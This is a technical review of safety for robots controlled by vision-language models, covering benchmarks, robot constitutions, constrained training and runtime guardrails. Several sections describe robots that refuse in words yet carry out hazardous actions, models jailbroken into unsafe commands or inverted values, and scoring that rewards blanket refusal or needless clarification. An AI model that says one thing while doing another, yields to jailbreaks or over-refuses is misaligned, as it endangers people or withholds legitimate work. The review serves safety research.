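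The rejection rate is the share of hazardous instructions that a robot refuses. On SafeAgentBench, even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. A robot that refused everything would score 100%, so the Singapore researchers want testers to report task success as well as the rejection rate. RoboJailBench, in the Fudan survey, also contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones.

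Both the Sydney and the Singapore surveys describe models that refuse a request in words but carry it out anyway. Testers therefore also have to check what the robot does, because a test based only on the model's reply would count these cases as correct refusals.

Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that a robot can stop or ask for a slower check when it is unsure. Testers sort $N$ decisions into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and calculate

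$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct decisions in a group and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence. If a model is 95% confident in 900 decisions and gets 95% of them right, but is 90% confident in another 100 and gets only 40% right, its calibration error is 0.05. That looks small, but the robot has acted confidently and wrongly 60 times in the second group. If those 100 decisions are the ones that involve children, the average hides the errors the family most needs to know about.

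At the planning layer, Li and colleagues at Fudan cite the DESPITE benchmark, which gives separate scores for the ability to plan and the ability to plan safely. Language models produced dangerous plans even where they were good at the tasks, so a company cannot assume that a more capable planner will be safer.

### Deliberate misuse as a safety requirement

The security researchers address deliberate misuse, which ISO 21448 and the guidewords of a hazard and operability study leave out. An engineer who adds the Sydney team's threat types to the study's worksheet has to ask who might want the knife thrown, what that person can say or change, and which layer would stop the attack.

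The attack benchmarks also let engineers specify and test when a system should refuse an instruction. Yu and colleagues included the rejection of dangerous instructions in SimLingo's safety case but left adversarial instructions to future work. The benchmarks supply test cases for these. But the Fudan survey includes research on attackers who try to stall a robot by exploiting its caution, so a company would have to specify when the robot must keep working as well as when it must stop.

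The attacker's view fits less well with the rest of a risk assessment. For a single command, the probability of harm through an attack is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{attack})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attack})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{success})$$

Security papers report how often attempted attacks succeed. The harm a successful attack causes depends on the machine and its safeguards. Hardly anyone has data on how often attacks are attempted, and that rate can change within a day once an attack becomes public.

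Huang and colleagues come closest to estimating how likely an attack is when they sort attackers by what they know. An attacker with the model's parameters and the robot's full specification can do the most damage, but is rare and usually an insider. An attacker who can only talk to the robot could be anybody, but has to rely on trial and error. This sorting would help a company rank threats, but it doesn't provide a rate to use in a safety case.

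The surveys also don't settle how much risk is acceptable. The Singapore team says the balance between safety and usefulness depends on the setting, and that a surgical assistant may need a near-zero tolerance for unsafe actions. CostNav, one of the benchmarks they cover, subtracts the weighted costs of collisions, spilled cargo and delays from a delivery robot's revenue. If a firm set the cost of hitting a pedestrian too low, a dangerous robot would get a good score.

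Misunderstandings that involve no attacker fit these surveys' categories worst. The Sydney survey notes that a robot may behave differently when told to "pick up the red ball from the table" and to "grab the red ball off the table", two sentences a chatbot would probably treat alike. The example appears in the discussion of jailbreaks, though nobody is attacking the robot, because the survey has no category for ordinary speech that goes wrong. The Fudan survey similarly lists studies of hallucination under attacks on cognition, although a model can invent an object without being attacked.

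How a failure is labelled affects how a company tries to fix it. If the company treats the spoiled jigsaw as a security failure, it will look for an intruder or a suspicious phrase, even though the customer only said "clear the table". The Fudan survey partly covers such cases under "contextual risk", where something in the scene makes a harmless instruction hazardous, and several new semantic-safety benchmarks test for this. That category would include a pan placed on a plastic chair but not the jigsaw, where the harm depends on what the customer meant.

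The dispute over the pills raises a different problem, because defences against attack generally assume that the system can tell whose instructions are legitimate. To the son, his mother's request to leave the pills out is an attempt to get round a safety rule, and she could say much the same about his request.

### Certification and the standards they cite

"Certified" has two meanings in this literature. In machine learning, certified robustness means a mathematical guarantee, such as the one randomised smoothing provides. A product certificate is a judgement about a whole machine in its intended use, so a robot with certified robustness could still be far from earning one.

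Li and colleagues in Singapore call for certified robustness but explain that it is hard to achieve for a VLA, because the proof would have to cover changes to images, words and joint readings together, hold for a whole sequence of actions, and be fast enough to run while the robot moves. MMCert provides robustness proofs for models with several kinds of input, and the Fudan survey describes it as the first certified defence for such models. Its developers tested it on video clips and pictures of food rather than on robots.

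The Singapore team is the most specific on product certification. They cite ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 for industrial robots and conclude that a VLA must work with certified safety mechanisms, supervisory control and emergency stops rather than run such a machine as an unconstrained controller. Security researchers have reached much the same advice as Bloomfield and Rushby. For medical robots, the team cites device approval in the United States and the European Union. They name no vehicle safety standard in their pages on driving, although they rate regulation in that field as mature.

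They also see a mismatch between the verifiable, auditable behaviour that regulators expect and models that are opaque and partly random. They propose VLAs that record their decisions for regulators, benchmark results matched to regulatory risk categories, and rules that divide liability among developers, integrators and operators.

Like Firoozi and colleagues, the Singapore researchers want developers to repeat safety tests whenever a model changes, because fine-tuning can undo safe behaviour without anyone noticing. In a fleet, every robot with the same model can make the same mistake at the same time, which safety engineers would treat as a common-mode failure across machines.

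The Sydney researchers mention standards more briefly. They say keeping the rules and other evidence from defences such as RoboGuard would help a company comply with "ISO 61508". They presumably mean IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety for electronic control systems. Such records could support a safety case, but the company would also need a hazard analysis to show that it had written the right rules.

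### Accountability and human oversight

*Embodied Intelligence Security with Vision-language Models*, a review by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two other Chinese institutions and University College London, covers more than attacks. The journal *Machine Intelligence Research* published it online on 13 July 2026. TranSpread's press release about the review, *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), covers many of the same topics: hallucination, forged signs, backdoors, jailbreaks and the need to protect the whole path from sensor to movement.

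The reviewers connect these with accountability, fairness, privacy, environmental sustainability and human oversight. Their countermeasures include intent alignment and help with ambiguous instructions. They also want a robot to explain what it is doing, recognise when it is uncertain and fall back to safe behaviour. A household robot that asked its user to clarify an ambiguous instruction would meet part of that requirement.

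Defences that require a robot to watch constantly for hazards also collect information about who lives in the house, what they own and how they treat each other, and the reviewers count this exposure as a privacy risk. The TranSpread release lists encryption and related techniques among the remedies. These take computing time, however, and according to the release, many existing safeguards are unsuitable for real-time use partly because of the computation they require.

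The reviewers recommend continuous monitoring and human oversight of critical decisions, and expect better design to make responsibility easier to trace after a failure. Human oversight suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to lift a ban on hot drinks, but not an emergency stop that has to begin at once. It also depends on who is overseeing. The teenager who asks for the knives may be the only person in the room, and asking him to confirm the throw would not make it safer. The company would have to send the question to someone else, such as a parent, and the robot would have to keep hold of the knife until that person replied.

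## Written rules, learned constraints and tests of semantic safety

A robot can refuse to throw a knife only if someone has specified that it should, in a form the robot can use. Developers mostly do this in one of two ways. They write rules in ordinary language in the model's prompt, or they assign costs to unwanted events and train the robot to keep those costs low.

Kinematic safety means avoiding collisions, excessive force and movements beyond joint limits, while semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a soft toy on a hot stove, peanuts served to someone with a nut allergy, and a knife pointed at a person. There are too many such cases to list in full.

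Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* illustrates the difference with a kettle. A robot tilts the kettle in the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a limit on speed or force would allow both. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) divides the subject further into action safety (physical limits), decision safety (whether an action suits the context) and human-centred safety (whether it fits people's intentions, norms and expectations). Putting a hot pan on a plastic chair is a failure of decision safety, while the packed-away jigsaw belongs under human-centred safety because it poses no danger.

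### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules that a developer places at the start of the model's prompt. It is a longer version of the system prompt that Feakins and colleagues matched to value specification in ISO/PAS 8800. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, had AI models write most of the rules from pictures of everyday scenes:

1. The researchers took a frame from a video that a robot, or a person wearing a camera, had recorded in a home or office.
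2. The VLM Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it.
3. The VLM invented several contexts for the new picture. For each one it wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules to prevent the undesirable ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
4. A merging process went through the rules and kept a new one only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.
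5. To amend a rule, a language model imagined a situation that broke it and wrote a change to deal with that situation, repeating this until it found no more.

Context matters because "grasp the chainsaw" may be a good instruction for a demolition robot but a bad one for a robot butler clearing a dining table. Short rules can also backfire, so they may need amending. For example, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbids injuring a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

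Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on their ASIMOV Benchmark. Its validation set contains 2,273 instructions based on the altered pictures, on injury reports from American hospitals and on invented dilemmas. A model given a constitution judges whether each instruction violates it, while a model without one judges whether the instruction is undesirable. The score, called alignment, is the share of verdicts that match human labels.

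They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
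| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. In normal use, the best generated constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and even that comparison is imprecise because the two models answered different questions. Most of the benefit came under the adversary prompt. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, still works when the prompt reverses the model's sense of good and bad, whereas "do what a good person would do" does not. But the adversary prompt is milder than a real attack because it tells the model to keep obeying its rules, an instruction a real attacker would leave out.

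Amendment helped some constitutions and harmed others. Five rounds raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The best score may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions and the top one probably benefited from luck.

A score of 87.7% means the model's answer differs from the human label on about one instruction in eight. The highest-scoring constitution is also as long as a short novel, which slows the robot and makes human review impractical. A 32-rule alternative of 12,545 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems like a better trade-off.

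In a further test, a second model checked seven dangerous commands that a jailbroken driving model had produced. It caught all seven with some constitutions, and also without one when it was prompted to reason step by step and warned about jailbreaks. Because all seven commands were dangerous, a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

Some developers instead turn rules into formal logic, as in RoboGuard. But a formal language limits what people can express, as Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*. One of the generated rules, for example, requires the robot to pass objects "safely and respectfully", and it is hard to imagine a formula for that.

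### Training under a cost limit

A constitution's effectiveness depends on how well the model can interpret it, and a VLA that turns images directly into movements may not follow written rules at all. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the limits into training. Its four stages are to model the safety requirements, provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour, train the policy under constraints, and test the result on targeted cases.

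The third stage uses a constrained Markov decision process, in which the robot collects a reward $r_t$ for progress on its task and a separate cost $c_t$ for unsafe events. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over many episodes and $d$ is the limit. The separate limit is meant to stop a robot from offsetting unsafe events with better task performance. If each unsafe event instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward, a robot could make up for breaking a glass by clearing tables quickly.

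Developers usually enforce the limit with a Lagrangian method, as *ShieldVLA* (2026) explains. They solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-d\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the average total reward and $J_C$ the average total cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ works as an adjustable penalty. While the average cost is above the limit, training raises $\lambda$ and unsafe events become more expensive. Once the cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ comes down again.

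On mobile manipulation tasks, in which a robot moves around and handles objects, the method cut the cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85%, according to Paper Notes' summary of the *SafeVLA* paper. This is a good result because safety training often makes robots worse at their tasks, though about a sixth of the original cost remains.

The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose a developer sets $d=1$ and counts a bumped chair as 1 and a scalded child as 100. A robot that bumps one chair every evening meets the limit. So does a robot that behaves perfectly for 99 evenings and scalds a child on the hundredth, because

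$$\frac{99\times 0+1\times 100}{100}=1$$

The limit does rule out some behaviour. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality at most $d/k$ of episodes can have a cost of $k$ or more. If $d=1$ and scalding a child has a cost of $k=100$, the robot can scald a child in at most 1% of episodes. To lower that bound to one in a million, the developer would have to set $d$ at 0.0001 and would need an enormous number of trials to check that the robot met it.

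A developer could instead limit the average over the worst 5% of episodes, which for 100 evenings means the worst five. The robot that bumps chairs would still score 1, but the one that scalds a child would score 20 and fail. Zhang and colleagues report that their trained robots handle rare risks and extreme failures well. That may be true of the cases they tested, but a limit on the average over all episodes does not guarantee it.

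*VLSA* (2025) raises a different objection, that training of this kind provides no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running, so the robot's behaviour depends entirely on the model's output.

*ShieldVLA* keeps the training approach but changes the objective. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. The robot learns to pursue its task where it can stay safe, and to recover when it is near danger. Across five benchmarks, this lowered the accumulated cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, and raised the success rate by 0.13. Because learning by trial and error can be dangerous, *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the costs of the robot's actions, so that the robot can learn from predicted accidents.

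Learned constraints still require someone to decide what counts as a cost. In *ShieldVLA*, a VLM scores scenes against a written rubric, so people don't have to label every moment by hand. The rubric is itself a set of written rules, so the method combines the two approaches.

### Judging danger in text, pictures and video

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first ASIMOV Benchmark with a harder one, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit of the robot. The researchers tested several sizes of GPT, Gemini and Claude models around September 2025.

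One written scenario comes from a real injury report about a three-year-old who had a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action would make things better or worse. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with the best models right about an action's effect 74% of the time and about the severity of the remaining risk 66% of the time. The lower figures matter more for a robot because it has to choose actions.

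Video was harder than text for most models. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at identifying the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury, with an average error of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a running toddler to cover 1.5 metres.

In the picture test, the model receives a limit, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and points to the objects that the robot may pick up. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples that listed each object and marked whether it was allowed, and its violation rate fell below that of every major model they tested. The measure counts only the forbidden objects a model points to, so a model that pointed at nothing would score perfectly. The researchers separately checked whether the trained model could still point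 accurately and found no significant loss.

### Matching safe and unsafe movements

A robot arm may fail to put a phone on a hot stove because it recognised the danger or because it dropped the phone. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. A robot that completes both tasks has the skill to place the power bank but lacks the judgement to keep it off the cooktop.

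HazardArena has 51 tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. The main experiments use ten pairs and four VLAs. Chen and colleagues trained each model only on safe demonstrations and found that as the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

The evaluation records three stages for each attempt: when the robot engages with the task, when it is about to cause the harm ("commit"), and when it completes the action. On the task of inserting an object into a power outlet, the VLA model NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of attempts and completed 34%, while VLA-Adapter reached it in 46% and completed 36%. NORA's completion rate was slightly lower because it failed more often after committing, not because it was safer.

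Chen and colleagues then added examples of refusals to the training data. In each, the robot receives a dangerous instruction, moves towards the objects and returns to its resting position before it can do harm. They also tried this on a real Franka Panda arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

| Robot model | Training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | Safe examples only | 25% | 22% |
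| VLA-Adapter, simulated | With refusals | 26% | 1% |
| π0, simulated | Safe examples only | 36% | 33% |
| π0, simulated | With refusals | 36% | 4% |
| π0, real arm | Safe examples only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The last row represents two dangerous completions in 500 trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous completions at about 1.3%. The robot completed as many safe tasks as before, so it did not become safer by giving up on tasks.

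But the refusal examples come from the same templates as the test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles dangers that the developer did not foresee. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. The model may have learned to associate certain words and objects with refusing without learning the reasons for refusing.

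The researchers also left the VLA unchanged and used a separate VLM to stop it before it could do harm. On average across the categories, the VLM caught 77% of dangerous cases and wrongly stopped 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, which include throwing away someone's valuables. The jigsaw would be at risk for the same reason. A VLM that scores scenes for *ShieldVLA* training could also miss property hazards, and training would then not penalize the robot for losing a ring.

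### Unclear and malicious commands in driving

*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on commands that a careful listener would question, which HazardArena leaves out. Its benchmark, SCD-Bench, has 5,043 questions about 824 road images. A passenger may say "follow the bus" when there are two buses, or ask the car to follow a cyclist who is riding the wrong way. The safe answer is to ask for clarification.

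Other questions contain malicious commands, such as an order to run a red light, or false descriptions of the scene, such as a mention of a police officer who isn't there. GPT-4o did well on these but much worse on unclear commands.

| Type of question | Safe answers, GPT-4o | Safe answers, InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious command | 99.39% | 95.39% |
| Command that is dangerous only in context | 92.60% | 20.51% |
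| False claim about an object | 97.21% | 92.60% |
| Contradictory command | 68.33% | 14.32% |
| Ambiguous or missing object | 42.48% | 0.61% |

InternVL2-8B had the highest average of the open models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score better. The results still show that a carmaker that tested only openly malicious commands would have concluded that both models were very safe.

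The scoring also favours caution. The section on unclear commands includes no clear ones for comparison, so a car that asked for clarification of every command, clear or not, would score 100%. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own, but human experts agreed with 99.74% of its judgements.

The four tests cover different parts of the problem:

| Test | Misread or unclear instructions | Unsafe instructions with a clear meaning | What the researchers score |
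|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | Not tested separately | Yes | Verdicts in text |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | No | Yes, as proposed actions and limits on the robot | Text answers, times and points on a picture |
| SCD-Bench | Yes | Yes | Text answers |
| HazardArena | No | Yes | Movements, in simulation and on a real arm |

Of the four, only SCD-Bench directly tests misread instructions, and it scores only text. HazardArena is the only one with a moving robot, but its instructions are clear. So none of them would show whether a robot told to "clear the table" would put away a jigsaw left on it. SCD-Bench comes closest, but its unclear commands conflict with something in the picture, whereas nothing in view would give the robot a reason to ask what "clear the table" meant.

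### Whether alignment training can be enough

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue that robots need layered guardrails that take account of context, because people can trick robots into unsafe actions. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researchers accept that alignment research has made chatbots much safer but believe that it falls dangerously short in robots.

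Part of the argument for a guardrail outside the model is that a robot cannot rely on blanket refusals for some physical actions. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse bomb recipes everywhere, because it should not give one to anyone. Pouring boiling water is usually fine, and a robot that always refused to do it would be useless, so it has to judge each case from what it sees. Jailbreaks show that a person can persuade the model to abandon that judgement, but an external guardrail would still be in place.

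The contrast with chatbots is overstated. Whether a chatbot should explain the lethal dose of a medicine also depends on who is asking and why, and over-refusal is a problem because developers have handled such context badly. But the conclusion requires only that training leaves too many failures, and jailbreaks are evidence that it does.

HazardArena provides the best evidence that alignment training can teach a robot about context, if the training data include physical situations as well as text. Refusal training taught π0 to carry out a movement in one context and not in another, and dangerous completions on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. A guardrail must also understand the scene, and the VLM that Chen and colleagues used as one missed every property hazard.

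This reply weakens the case against alignment training more than it weakens the case for guardrails. The HazardArena experiments did not include attempts to deceive the robot, and the dangers resembled those in its training. A company with a robot near a toddler would want both alignment training and a guardrail that fails in different situations from the model.

### Whose values the rules and labels contain

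The ASIMOV constitutions start from what Gemini classifies as undesirable, which reflects its developers' choices. People then vote on many of the test labels, and Sermanet and colleagues select constitutions that agree with the votes. They do not recommend one constitution for everyone. They suggest that voters should represent the people who will live or work with the robot, but leave collecting such votes to future work.

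In the researchers' own demonstrations, one system refused to let a knife cut an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. They describe this as a moral judgement on which people disagree rather than an error. Another generated rule forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but could suit some healthcare settings.

Other tests exclude such questions in advance. Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each item and removed items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes the cases where values differ. The pill scenario stays in because everyone agrees that a child should not swallow the pill, but a question about whether the grandmother may keep her pills on the table would probably be removed.

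In HazardArena, the researchers decide which actions are unsafe, drawing on ISO 13482 and an earlier Google DeepMind report. Their labels are mostly easy to accept, but a robot that follows them might not throw away an old ring even for someone who wants it gone. In SafeVLA-style training, whoever writes the cost function decides which actions are unsafe, and a family using the robot would find those decisions much harder to see than HazardArena's labels.

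SCD-Bench avoids choosing at all in its section on ethical dilemmas. The car's brakes have failed, and the model picks an option that favours the passenger, other people or the greatest overall benefit. The score rewards consistency:

$$\text{stable value}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shares of the three choices, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is its value when the model always makes the same choice. Phi-3.5-Vision favoured the passenger every time and scored 1.00. GPT-4o chose the greatest overall benefit in 91% of cases and scored 0.87. A predictable car is easier to regulate, but pedestrians would probably not accept that as a reason to prefer Phi-3.5-Vision. Its score may also not reflect a preference. The paper's description suggests that the options always appear in the same order. If so, a model that always answered "A" would appear to favour the passenger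 every time.

The people affected by written rules can read them, an advantage that none of these scores measures. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to put human safety first, which supports the son who wants the pills locked away. It also requires the robot to respect other people's property, which supports his mother, and to ask users when instructions are unclear, which doesn't help when two users give clear but opposite instructions. The family could see this gap in a list of 64 rules and add a rule of their own, but they could not do that with a constitution of 300,000 characters or a cost function that the manufacturer used in training.

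## Runtime guardrails and surveys of the whole robot system

Written rules and learned constraints act on the model, but an engineer can also put a check between the model and the motors. Three reviews cover such checks and the machine around them. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) reviews runtime guardrails, which are components outside the model that check, change or block its proposed actions. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers how faults and attacks spread from one part of a robot to another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how well a company has justified its trust in a robot.

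### Failures that raise no alarm

In a silent failure, a robot keeps running with high confidence on a wrong description of its surroundings. Much software fails visibly instead, as when a program crashes or a controller reports that a sensor has disconnected.

Or gives the example of a warehouse robot told to "move to the target pallet". Its map is out of date and shows a free aisle where a pallet now stands. A language filter passes the instruction because it is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed command because it relies on the map. The robot drives into the pallet, and no component reports a fault.

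In the formal version, the guardrail receives a proposed action, an estimate of the current state, a list of constraints and some evidence about reliability, such as the health of the sensors. It then makes a decision $\rho_t$, which is to authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. A silent failure occurs when $F_t = 1$:

$$F_t=\mathbb 1[\rho_t=\text{authorize}]\cdot\mathbb 1[M_t=0\ \text{or}\ V_t=0]$$

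$M_t$ is 1 if the guardrail would also have authorized the action had it received the true state. $V_t$ is 1 if the evidence was good enough to act on. Under this second condition, a robot that drives through an aisle it cannot see has failed even if the aisle turns out to be empty.

The definition covers errors about the state of the world but not rules that nobody thought of, because $M_t$ depends on the guardrail's own list of constraints. If nobody wrote a constraint about boiling water and children, a robot with perfect sensors could hand a toddler a mug of boiling water, and $F_t$ would be 0.

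### Seven things to check

Or lists seven functions for a guardrail. The right-hand column applies them to a household robot carrying boiling water.

| Function | Question | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic validity | Does the action fit the task, people's intent and the rules on misuse? | Who asked for the water, and for whom? |
| State validity | Is the estimate of the surroundings reliable enough? | Could a child be behind the chair? |
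| Physical feasibility | Can the machine do this within its limits? | Can the arm hold a full kettle at this speed? |
| Spatial and operational validity | May it do this here, at this stage of the job? | May it take hot drinks into the playroom? |
| Temporal validity | Will the action stay safe over the next few seconds? | Will the child arrive before the robot has left? |
| Fallback authority | What happens if the answer is no? | Where can the robot put the kettle down? |
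| Auditability | Can investigators reconstruct the decision? | Does the log show what the camera saw? |

The guardrail should authorize only actions that pass every check. Engineers have good mathematics for checking physical feasibility and parts of temporal validity, but much less for the first row.

### How a safety filter limits speed

The main mathematical tool is the control barrier function. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a wheeled robot near a person who is standing still, let $d$ be the distance in metres from the robot's base to the person, and let

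$$h=d-0.5$$

The robot is safe, in this sense, as long as its base stays at least half a metre away. The engineers then limit how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -h$$

Because the person is not moving, $h$ falls at the robot's approach speed. At 1.5 metres, $h$ is 1.0, so the robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. At 0.7 metres, $h$ is 0.2 and the limit is 0.2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit is zero. A robot that starts from 1.5 metres and always drives at the limit follows the curve $d(t)=0.5+e^{-t}$. It is 0.55 metres from the person after three seconds and never reaches half a metre.

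A safety filter checks each command the model outputs against this condition and replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. For example, if a VLA outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 0.7 metres, the filter sends 0.2 to the wheels, but it would leave an output of 0.1 unchanged.

The engineers have to choose a condition that the robot can physically meet. Driving at the limit from 1.5 metres requires the robot to brake at 1 metre per second squared at the start, which is gentle. The looser condition $dh/dt\ge-5h$ also works on paper, but it would let the robot approach at 5 metres per second from the same distance. The robot would then have to brake at 25 metres per second squared, far more than wheels can manage on a kitchen floor.

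Moving people also complicate the guarantee. Suppose a toddler 1.5 metres away runs towards the robot at 2 metres per second. The distance is allowed to shrink by at most 1.0 metre per second, so the robot has to back away at 1 metre per second or faster. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no speed it can choose will satisfy the limit.

### Boiling water at a safe distance

Now suppose a child asks for a drink and the VLA mistakenly fills the mug from the kettle. The robot drives towards the child, who is standing still 1.5 metres away. The filter slows the robot as it gets closer, and after three seconds the base is 0.55 metres from her. The robot then extends its arm, which can reach 0.7 metres, and slowly holds out a mug of boiling water. The value of $h$ stays positive throughout and never falls too fast, so the filter does not intervene.

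Measuring the distance from the gripper instead of the base would prevent this handover, but it would also prevent every other handover, because the gripper could never come within half a metre of a person. The company would have to allow a smaller distance for handovers, and the formula would then permit the robot to hand over boiling water as well as cold water.

The engineers could add a temperature sensor and require a larger distance for hot objects, which is the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. This would address boiling water, a hazard somebody anticipated, but not bleach in a drinking glass. Tests of semantic safety exist because nobody can list all such cases. As Or acknowledges, a barrier function doesn't establish whether the state estimate is valid, whether the proposal makes sense for the people involved, or whether the rules of the place permit it.

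### Looking ahead, and handing over control

A barrier function limits the robot's current action. A reachability check calculates where the robot and the people around it could be over the next few seconds, given how hard the robot can brake and how fast people can move. It rejects an action if any of those possible futures is unsafe.

For a robot approaching something stationary, a simple calculation of stopping distance does much of this work:

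$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}+d_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the braking deceleration. In Or's example, a robot travels at 1.2 metres per second with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres to stop. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that the sensors can confirm are clear, the guardrail should slow or stop the robot, no matter how likely the aisle is to be empty.

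The check is much stricter when people might move. Suppose a child is 1.5 metres away and the company requires the robot to be at rest before she could touch it. With the same delay and brakes, and no margin, the robot may travel at about 1.8 metres per second if she is certain to stand still. If she might run towards it at 2 metres per second, the limit falls to about 0.6 metres per second. A robot that always allows for the worst case would move very slowly much of the time, and its owner might be tempted to switch the check off.

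A fallback design uses the same calculation to decide when to switch controllers. Feng and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller runs the machine until safety may be at risk, then a backup takes over. In the kitchen, the VLA would stay in control as long as the robot could still brake to a stop half a metre from the person. At 1.0 metre per second the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop, so the backup would have to take over at 1.06 metres at the latest. The barrier function would already have cut the speed to 0.56 metres per second at that distance. The fallback design therefore interferes later but brakes harder, which could cause a spill if the robot is carrying a full mug.

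Neither method stops the handover of boiling water, since a robot that approaches slowly can always stop in time. The fallback might make things worse by freezing the arm with the mug in front of the child. Yang and colleagues point out that an immediate stop can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot. They suggest retreating or putting the object down instead. But to put down the mug safely, the fallback has to find a surface out of the child's reach, which takes some of the same scene understanding that engineers did not trust the VLA to have.

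### Grading a guardrail

Robot benchmarks mostly record whether the robot completed its task. Or sets out seven requirements for testing the guardrail itself:

- Give it unreliable information about the surroundings and see whether it notices.
- See whether it intervenes on invalid actions without interrupting valid ones.
- Include the rules of the particular site.
- Record whether each decision came before the robot was committed to moving.
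- Check that the fallback was safe.
- Compare results across models and machines.
- Check that the records are complete enough to reconstruct what happened.

In an invented test, a robot proposes 1,000 movements, of which 50 are invalid. The guardrail intervenes on 48 of the 50, so its unsafe-action intervention rate is 96%. It intervenes on only 40 of the 50 before the robot is committed to the movement, so its pre-commit intervention rate is 80%. It also interrupts 95 of the 950 valid movements, a false block rate of 10%. The pre-commit rate matters most to the family, because the other eight interventions come too late to prevent the movement.

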